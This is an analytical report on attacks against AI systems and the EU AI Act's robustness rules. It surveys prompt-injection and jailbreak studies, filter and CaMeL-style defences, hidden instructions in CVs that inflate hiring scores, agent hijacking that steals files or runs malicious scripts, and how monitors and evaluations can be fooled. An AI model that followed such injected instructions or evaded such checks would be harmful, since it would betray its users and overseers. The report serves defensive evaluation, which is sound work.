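People were the most successful attackers. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The comparison somewhat favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Few of their submissions worked. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% did, the same share as without the defence. A provider could accurately report this as "99.8% of attacks blocked",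 even though the defence had not lowered the success rate and someone had still got through.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence works at all, as security researchers usually do. They deliberately assumed ample computing power, and their search could see the filters' confidence scores, which a provider can hide. Their results therefore don't show what a typical attacker can do, and a defence that failed their test may still stop amateurs.

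### Training models to resist

Adversarial training gives image classifiers real but incomplete protection, but the equivalent did badly for language models. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to training on weak attacks or attacks prepared in advance. A model learns to resist those examples and similar ones, whereas adversarial training for images keeps generating new attacks.

Doing the same for text takes a lot of computation. A well-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps for images. Even with that many queries, the text attack is less reliable than the image attack.

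Training has nevertheless made old attacks much less useful. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested leading models with roughly 50,000 fixed-template attempts each, using techniques such as encodings and role-play, and found that at most 0.2% succeeded. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal. Successful attacks of this kind usually took only one or two revisions. A provider that tested a 2026 model only against known jailbreaks would therefore get a very reassuring result, for the same reason that the original tests of the 12 defences gave reassuring results.

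Training a model to refuse can also make it less useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, without the safeguards that the company adds in its products. Of the models tested, it helped most often with legitimate security work and with "dual-use" tasks, which could serve either defenders or attackers, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Defenders and attackers can make the same request, such as a search for flaws in a program, so the model can't always help one group and refuse the other.

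### Filters

Developers can add a filter to any model without retraining it, and one filter can protect many products. But a filter that is itself a trained model has the same weakness as the model behind it. An attacker can search for text that passes the filter and still diverts the model, and Nasr and colleagues found such text even when they combined several filters.

The successful injections often looked harmless. A request to email a colleague or delete a temporary file can be routine or an attack depending on the context, and a filter that processes the text without that context can't distinguish the two. If the developer makes the filter stricter, it blocks more legitimate text. With PIGuard, the Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it, and the attacker still succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

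In a hiring tool, false alarms could harm honest applicants. A security engineer's CV that describes work on prompt injection might contain the phrases that a filter looks for. If the software rejected the CV automatically, the filter would reduce the accuracy that Article 15 also requires. The provider could send flagged CVs to a person instead, though it would need enough staff to read them.

David C warns especially against filters that block known phrases, because attackers have endless ways to rephrase an instruction. He also advises buyers to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

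Developers with far more resources than most providers face the same trade-off. Anthropic set Opus 5.5's filters against cyberattack requests to block more than it would like, as a temporary safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This is a reasonable choice for preventing catastrophic misuse, because a few refused requests do little harm by comparison. A bank's customers might find a similar margin less acceptable if it delayed their loan applications.

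### Limiting what an agent can do

If some injections will always get through, the designer can try to make them harmless. David C recommends assuming that whoever writes the text an agent reads can use any tool the agent has. He passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email should then be able to do only what the stranger is allowed to do. Ordinary software has to enforce this, because an instruction to the model is itself text that an injection can override.

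CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, allows an agent to do more than this rule would. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the agenda to the person named in the meeting notes. The system then works as follows:

1. One model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts an email address and sends the agenda there.
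2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no access to any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each action, it checks whether a security policy allows that value to be used in that way.

An injection in the notes can't add a step that forwards the payroll file, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. Parameterised queries provide a similar separation. The injection could still make the second model return the attacker's address. But the software records that the address came from notes that outsiders could edit, so a policy can require the user to confirm it.

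On AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seven-point loss is small compared with the losses from several of the filters, although the two studies used different models. Nasr and colleagues didn't attack CaMeL or similar designs, because in most of their scenarios the attack was certain to fail. They point out that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. An agent can't plan in advance if the user says "do whatever the client asks in this email", because the plan depends on the untrusted text. Somebody also has to write the policies, and users who must confirm actions frequently may stop reading what they approve.

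For many high-risk systems, the larger problem is that the answer itself can do the harm. A hiring tool built like CaMeL would stop instructions hidden in a CV from sending emails or opening other applicants' files. But the second model would still score the CV, and the hidden instructions could still raise that score. CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the system takes and where data may go, but not whether a summary or score is right.

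The provider could reduce this risk by giving the model a narrower task. For example, the model could be limited to filling in fixed fields, such as qualifications and years of experience, from which ordinary code would calculate the score. A hidden instruction could then do little more than add false qualifications, which an applicant can also do by lying. The firm can check certificates before making an offer. But the tool would no longer take into account anything that doesn't fit into a field, such as how well an applicant explains a change of career.

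Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. Article 15 may therefore not cover an ordinary email assistant, even though an attacker could do serious damage through it with a prompt injection.

### How often do attacks on current models succeed?

Most of the detailed public figures come from Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 separates results by the type of environment the agent works in, which other developers' cards do not. The table combines these figures with others from VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and with more recent ones from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. "Safeguards" are protections that Anthropic adds around the model, and Gray Swan is a security firm that tests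 AI systems.

| Claude model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
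| Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The rows don't form one series. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate in coding than the older Opus 4.6, perhaps because the test became harder, the model became weaker, or both. The clearest sign of progress is in the last two rows, where the rate falls by almost two thirds on the same test with the same number of attempts.

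A single-attempt success rate also predicts poorly how often a persistent attacker will succeed. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and more than 99% of the time within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Apparently some cases fail within a few attempts while others withstand many, so a tester has to run the 100 attempts to measure the success rate over 100 attempts.

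Opus 5 did best in the browser, where attackers succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. By contrast, VentureBeat describes the browser as a much weaker point than coding for Opus 4.8. Opus 5's result is impressive, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true success rate is zero. Even if they were a random sample of the situations the agent will face, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Real attackers also look for situations where an agent is weakest.

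Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The system card reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test, but it also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A provider therefore can't assume that upgrading its model will improve every kind of resistance.

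### Can the problem be solved inside the model?

Anthropic's figures and David C's argument are compatible, because the figures measure how often attacks succeed, while he is concerned with what a system can guarantee. His argument shows that current language models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data, but it doesn't follow that attacks must succeed often. A person also receives instructions and information through the same eyes and ears, and an experienced accountant will ignore most fraudulent payment requests, though some could still fool them.

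The low figures warrant caution because many earlier defences also had reported rates near zero. The evidence for Opus 5 is better, since an outside firm designed the general test and attackers could try 15 times. But Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries, and several of the defences they tested would have looked much stronger with a limit of 15. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to say otherwise, admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

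The number of attempts that matters depends on the product. An applicant can usually send one CV per vacancy, but the single-attempt rate understates the risk if the tool runs on a publicly available model. Applicants can then experiment with that model beforehand, and one who finds a wording that works can share it with thousands of others. Their applications would be much more successful than independent first attempts. The provider can slow this down by keeping its own prompt secret and watching for repeated wording, but the experiments take place outside its system.

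David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Article 9 supports this, since a provider must judge the residual risk of its own product to be acceptable. An attack success rate of 2% may well be acceptable for a tool that drafts interview questions for a recruiter to edit. It is harder to defend for a tool that rejects applicants without anyone reading their CVs, because each successful injection can take an interview away from an honest applicant, who will probably never find out.

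## Can monitoring make up for a vulnerable model?

Every defence described so far lets some attacks through. Article 15 therefore asks for measures to detect, respond to and control attacks as well as prevent them. In July, after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, senior Commission officials also said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). A provider has four main kinds of monitoring to choose from:

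| Method | What it observes | What triggers an alert | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | A single input | A score above a threshold | The system rejects the input or sends it to a person |
| Drift detection | All inputs or outputs over days or weeks | A large change from a reference period | Staff look for the cause and may retrain the model |
| Query-pattern monitoring | A sequence of inputs | Many similar inputs | The provider blocks or investigates the sender |
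| Logging | Events inside the system | Nothing by itself | Investigators reconstruct what happened |

### Detecting unusual inputs

An anomaly detector scores each input by how much it resembles an attack and flags those that score above a threshold. Developers don't know what future attacks will look like, so they often set the threshold using clean inputs alone. For example, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) counts how many attack-associated internal features an image activates. If the developer accepts false alarms on 2% of clean images, the threshold is the count that only 2% of a clean sample exceeds.

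*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports some of the best published figures for detecting attacks. It describes a detector for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. The detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The attackers had full access to the classifier but didn't try to evade the detector.

Detectors that researchers tested only on known attacks have generally done much worse against attackers who knew about the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) aimed attacks directly at four existing kinds of detector. They also built their own detector, a second model that checks how strongly it supports the classifier's answer, and trained it on attacks designed to fool both models. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 next to Wan and Yang's for ImageNet.

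| Detector | Attack | False alarms | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | On the classifier only, maximum norm 3/255 | 0.027% | 99.97% |
| Four existing detectors | On classifier and detector, maximum norm 8/255 | 5% | 0–0.6% |
| Second model | On classifier and detector, maximum norm 8/255 | 5% | 38.8% |
| Second model | On classifier and detector, Euclidean norm 3 | 5% | 2.7% |

The second model was trained only against changes limited by the maximum norm, which probably explains the last row. But it caught 62% of the Euclidean attacks on a different set of photographs, so a provider can't predict the result for its own images from results on someone else's.

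Some detectors depend on a secret, such as the random key used in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). That detector's detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 65% when the attacker knew three quarters of the key and 55%, close to chance, when the attacker knew all of it. This weakness is limited because a provider can guard the key and replace it after a leak, even though it can't keep a published method secret.

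### Ten attacks in a million inputs

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which ten are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. It will raise about 10,000 false alerts and nine or ten true ones. In general, the share of alerts that are genuine is

π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f)

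Here π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. In the example, the result is about one in 1,050. If each alert takes two minutes to check, someone will spend more than eight working weeks finding fewer than ten attacks.

Lowering the false alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. At VoteAlign's rates, the same million inputs would produce 270 false alerts and ten true ones, which one person could check in little more than a day. At the second model's rates, they would produce 50,000 false alerts and about four true ones. Part of VoteAlign's advantage comes from a second test that must confirm each alert. In repeated experiments, this test removed 62% of the false alarms and raised the average number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

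The calculation also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1% of inputs were attacks, nearly half of the original detector's alerts would be genuine. Attacks may be that common on a public chatbot that people constantly try to jailbreak, but almost certainly not on a hospital scanner.

The detector is useful despite its 10,000 false alerts. A reviewer who checked every alert would see nearly all ten attacks, whereas checking 10,000 inputs at random would give only about a one in ten chance of finding even one. But the provider can't reasonably act on every alert automatically, because it would then turn away 10,000 honest people to stop ten attackers.

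### Drift

Drift detection compares recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period. Lenders often use the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of recent applicants in group i and bᵢ is the share in the earlier period. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and a value above 0.25 needs investigation.

Suppose the share of applicants who report no existing loans rises from 40% to 55% because a tip about hiding loans has spread online. The index is 0.15 · ln(0.55/0.40) − 0.15 · ln(0.45/0.60), or about 0.09. Up to 150 in every 1,000 applicants could be lying, and the lender's monitoring would still show nothing unusual. Ten attacks in a million inputs would barely change the index.

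A lower threshold would catch the loan trick, but it would also react to a recession, a new advertising campaign or a change in the form. Drift detection is therefore best at noticing that many people have started doing the same thing, but it can't show whether they mean harm. An attacker can also avoid detection by changing the data slowly, especially if the provider keeps updating the reference period.

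Drift can also disable an anomaly detector. Wan and Yang set thresholds on ordinary photographs, aiming for false alarms on 0.5% of images, then switched to satellite images. Three of the detectors they compared with VoteAlign flagged between 33% and 57% of normal satellite images. Resetting the thresholds with satellite images brought false alarms down to 0.3% or less, but the share of attacks these detectors caught fell from 84–93% to 27–32%. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on the 2,000 satellite images tested. A provider whose customers start using the product on a new kind of data needs to retest the detector as well as the model.

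### Suspicious queries and rate limits

An attacker without access to a model's parameters has to experiment by sending it queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that attackers who see only the model's final answer can need tens of thousands of very similar queries. The existing system Blacklight looks for these by computing short fingerprints of each image and comparing them with those of earlier queries.

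Harmless queries can be similar too, such as successive frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second test, which uses the model's confidence scores. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answer, so the researchers expect the scores to follow a pattern over time that ordinary video wouldn't produce. Their system identified all the attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier systems. It also withstood an attack designed to evade this kind of monitoring.

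After an alert, the provider might ban the account, report it to the authorities or examine the queries. A service with 10,000 honest customers and a 6% false alarm rate could wrongly flag 600 of them, so an automatic ban would be a poor choice.

Rate limits slow an attack even if nobody detects it. With a limit of 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days from one account. An attacker with 100 accounts needs one day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on the checks on who can open an account. Neither measure helps much against someone who prepares the attack on a substitute model and sends the real system a single input.

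### Fallbacks and second models

A system that detects a problem needs a safe fallback, such as switching to a simpler program, handing the case to a person or stopping. Each option has a drawback for ordinary users, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary cases sends those to the fallback too. An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback. If a bank's fallback is a short list of fixed rules that applicants know how to satisfy, someone could submit a strange-looking application just to avoid the model.

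*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes backup components and handover to a human in its checks for Article 15, but classifies both as controls rather than tests. An assessor could therefore confirm that a fallback exists without measuring how well it works under attack.

Redundancy is very effective against accidents. If two components each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, they fail together only 0.01% of the time. Attacks break the assumption that the failures are unrelated. Vashagh and Razavi-Far started their second model as a copy of the first. An attacker who targeted both models got past the check 99.8% of the time when the second model had not been trained on attacks, and 53.8% of the time when it had.

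Two models built by different teams from different data should share fewer weaknesses than a model and its copy. But attackers already rely on adversarial examples transferring from a substitute model to the real one, so a provider shouldn't assume that independent development is enough. It would have to attack both models at once and count how often both fail. Checking a different kind of evidence is more promising. For example, a bank can confirm an applicant's income with the employer, whose answer doesn't change when someone alters the pixels in a photograph of a payslip.

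### Do human reviewers notice?

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override an output and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

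Bartoldson and colleagues found that people are often better than models at classifying attacked images. But the people in their study judged the images for themselves, whereas a reviewer at work usually sees the model's answer first.

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Nobody had attacked the scans, but a successful attack would also leave a radiologist with a normal-looking scan and a wrong suggestion. Attacks might be even harder to catch, because an attacker can choose which wrong answer to produce.

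The reviewer may also see nothing suspicious. A recruiter who opens a CV with hidden white text sees an ordinary CV with a high score and would have to read it closely to realise the score is too high. The legal analysis in *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A warning in the manual will do little to make a recruiter who has to get through 200 CVs a day read each one closely.

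For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers start from the same wrong suggestion. A hospital or employer could instead ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's output.

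### Logs and incident reports

Investigating an attack requires records. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, part of an online edition of the Act, states that high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. For remote biometric identification, they must include the times of use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The Act sets no minimum contents for other high-risk systems, so the provider of a hiring tool, for example, has to decide which events are relevant.

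The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each use of the model, which helps to find harmful inputs and detect drift, and recording which version of the data each model was trained on. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the second record shows which models learned from it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't sufficient when people and AI work together, because many failures come from breakdowns in oversight. For example, a log might show when a recruiter approved a ranking, but not whether the recruiter had opened any of the CVs.

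Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. That may be too short if an attacker uses a backdoor once and the provider discovers it a year later.

Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, following a written plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* shows that the Commission now has to publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for hiring, credit and other Annex III systems.

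Some attacks will lead to a report to the authorities. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

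The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives providers at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident involves critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, but providers must report them only if one of the listed harms follows.

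Providers will therefore never report attacks they don't notice, and they don't have to report attacks they block in time. Other providers may then not learn about a method that could work against them. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter on reporting, since manufacturers must report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting even if nobody has been seriously harmed. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act covered the break-in at Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents.

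Under the reporting rules, a provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that finds a backdoor and immediately retrains its model could destroy the evidence. Before retraining, it should take the system out of use, save a copy of the model and its logs, and notify the authority.

### Harms that can and can't be reversed

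Monitoring can compensate for a weak model only if someone can act before the harm becomes permanent. Suppose a recruitment firm discovers after three weeks that hidden text raised the scores of 12 CVs. If the employer hasn't filled the job, the firm can remove the text, run the ranking again and interview the people those CVs pushed down the list. The firm can also gain time, for example by waiting a week before sending rejections. A lender can do the same by holding a suspicious payment for a day.

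Some harms, such as the leak of a patient's record, leave no such interval. A car that misreads a road sign may crash within seconds. Cars fall mainly under EU vehicle legislation rather than Article 15, but they show what a detector would have to achieve.

VoteAlign adds 2.6 milliseconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels less than four centimetres. The bigger obstacle is deciding how the car should respond to an alert. If the car analyses ten images a second, a false alarm rate of 5% produces a false alarm every two seconds on average, and even VoteAlign's rate of 0.027% produces one about every six minutes. In practice the false alarms would come in clusters, because successive images are similar. A car that braked hard each time would cause accidents.

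The car could instead slow down gently and rely on its radar, which a sticker on a sign doesn't affect, but radar can't read signs. If the sticker hides a stop sign at a junction, the car may detect the attack and still fail to identify the stop sign.

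## What would an evaluation have to show?

A provider has to show that the defences it chooses work, and even specialists have often made mistakes in testing theirs. Many published defences failed as soon as someone else tested them. The mistakes in the original tests are a good guide to what a sound evaluation needs.

### How early tests misled

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The developers of all nine claimed protection against white-box attackers, but seven of the defences relied on gradient masking.

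Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the model classifies the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent can't use it to decide how to change the image. Athalye and his colleagues kept such steps in place when they ran the model, but ignored them when they calculated the gradient. The processed image closely resembled the original, so this gradient was accurate enough to guide the attack. Against defences that relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other. Adversarial training, also among the nine, doesn't hide the gradient, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

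By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke all 13 recent defences it examined, and most of the defended models were no more robust than an undefended one. Some developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others had made the attack maximise a quantity only loosely related to causing an error, so even fully maximising it might not have produced one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences.

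*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules for testing defences. Developers should state a threat model precise enough for an experiment to refute their claim of robustness, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and try as hard as they can to break the defence. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because those settings suit older defences.

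Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a faulty test. For example, something is wrong with the attack if a black-box version succeeds more often than a white-box one, or if it still fails when it may change the image without limit. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the five signs don't cover every case of hidden gradients. This matters to anyone writing a standard, because a test can pass such a checklist and still be faulty.

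*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Nasr and colleagues beat 12 defences for language models with adaptive attacks. They consider the testing of such defences worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago.

### A threat model for the product

A provider has to start from what its product is for and who might attack it, whereas research papers usually test a defence against a standard attack on standard images. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, divide that starting point into two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable, and what it must stay stable against.

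Two studies tested similar neural networks that look for disease in medical images. Both measured how well the classifier separated sick from healthy patients before and after a change to the images. In the first, researchers attacked a kidney cancer classifier with six methods, each at three strengths. This provides little evidence of how well the classifier would work on a new patient population. In the second, another team trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones, which provides no evidence of how well it would withstand an attack.

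For a hiring tool, a usable threat model might describe an applicant who knows how the tool works, can edit only their own CV, can practise on the underlying public model as often as they like, and submits one CV per vacancy. A tester can then try to manipulate the tool under the same conditions.

Carlini and colleagues add that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't refute a defence. This is fair for researchers, who should be able to study one problem at a time. But it gives providers a reason to leave the most likely attackers out of the threat model, since that is the easiest way to pass. An official therefore has to judge the threat model before looking at the results. If the hiring firm had assumed that applicants can't practise beforehand, an attack success rate of zero would be little evidence of robustness.

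### Which outcomes count?

A changed output isn't always harmful. Athalye and colleagues note that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not matter, so on ImageNet they counted an attack as successful only if the model chose a wrong class picked at random beforehand. Article 9 of the AI Act calls for a similar distinction, since it concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An attack that moves an applicant from tenth place to ninth does less harm than one that makes someone else lose an interview, though both change the ranking.

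*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, shows how an average can hide such differences. It describes indirect prompt injections against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The attackers tried to make the agent do five things, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. On average, 57% of attempts succeeded. The rate was much lower for stealing files, which is among the worst of the five outcomes, but it was high for running a malicious script, which can give an attacker control of the user's computer. A provider that reported only the average would leave out these separate rates, which are the most important result.

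The test also has to cover the whole product. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The chat results would be the wrong ones for a recruitment firm to rely on, because its attackers send documents.

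Safeguards around a model can also change the result. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports tests in which a filter could pass risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in about half of the coding runs, so the published coding figure partly measures Opus 4.8. Including the filter is the right way to test the product customers use, but it doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks on its own, so a provider needs both results. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defences often depend on one or two components, so testers should look for those and attack them first.

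### Attackers who adapt, and what they can spend

CAISI's work also shows how much an adaptive test can change a result. The strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using some of the simulated office tasks, and held back the rest for the final test. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, so an attacker wouldn't need to know exactly how a victim uses the agent.

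Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show a similar contrast in a much newer model. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that had worked in public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases overall and in 0.3% of coding cases. The company also used an automated attacker that the security firm Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios. This attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

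The two tests rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the benchmark, but the trained attacker succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5. A company choosing a model from the benchmark alone could pick the one that is weaker against a persistent attacker.

The second test is harsh in some ways, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, which few real attackers would have. But Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, which makes the test more lenient. Anthropic explains these conditions, so readers can judge the figures.

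Every evaluation should report such a budget: the number of queries, the computing power, the days of work, the testers' skills and what they knew about the system. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't truly secure if someone can beat it by running a cluster of graphics cards for a day. This is a sensible standard for judging defences, but a provider also needs to know what a successful attack is worth to its own attackers. A single job applicant won't rent a cluster to get an interview, but a business that sells doctored CVs might. Reporting success rates at several budgets would cover both kinds of attacker.

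### What do 300 failed attacks prove?

Suppose a tester attacks a hiring tool 300 times and never succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of success, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 300 independent attack attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1% per attempt, because a 1% rate would produce 300 straight failures only about 5% of the time. More generally, the 95% upper bound after n failures and no successes is roughly 3/n.

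At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows how many failed attacks it takes to rule out such a risk.

| Attacks, all failed | Upper bound per attempt | Upper bound over 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Willison (2026) describes a public experiment that matches the last row, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to make his AI assistant reveal a secret by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. Willison found this surprising and encouraging, but he still advises against using such an agent where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

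The statistics support his caution. The bounds in the table hold only if future attacks are drawn at random from the same distribution as the tested ones, but a real attacker looks for attacks outside that distribution. If CAISI had run the old attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet another 10,000 times, the estimate would have become more precise but stayed around 11%, far from 81%.

In an extreme example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have a less than 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who can follow the gradient might find one in a few steps.

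A tester can partly avoid this problem by counting attackers instead of attempts. Suppose ten independent teams each spend two weeks on a system, adapting their methods to it as they go, and all fail. The 95% upper bound on the chance that another such team succeeds is then 26%. If only one team tries and fails, the bound is 95%, which is almost no information. Few providers will hire even two teams, and these figures assume that future attackers resemble the testers. The provider can make a stronger case by also explaining why the attacks failed, for instance because the tool has no means of sending data out.

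### Why attempts differ

The 63% figure also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. The results for Opus 4.5 didn't fit this assumption. Those for Fable 5.1 don't either, because all 200 attempts failed in nine of the 40 scenarios.

An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every CV template gives an attacker a 1% chance per try, or that one template in 100 always lets the attack through and the rest never do. In the second case, trying 100 times with the same template usually achieves nothing, but an applicant who finds the weak template succeeds every time. Evaluations should therefore report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of separate cases in which an attack succeeded, after one attempt and after as many as the threat model allows.

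Attackers can also share what works. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. About 3% of the attacks succeeded, but attackers achieved success rates near 100% on a benchmark the researchers built from the competition.

Estimating the effect of 1,000 attempts from the effect of ten is risky. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that when someone keeps asking a model for harmful material, the success rate grows slowly with the number of answers sampled, but that adding an adversarial prompt can make the growth exponential. In CAISI's test, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

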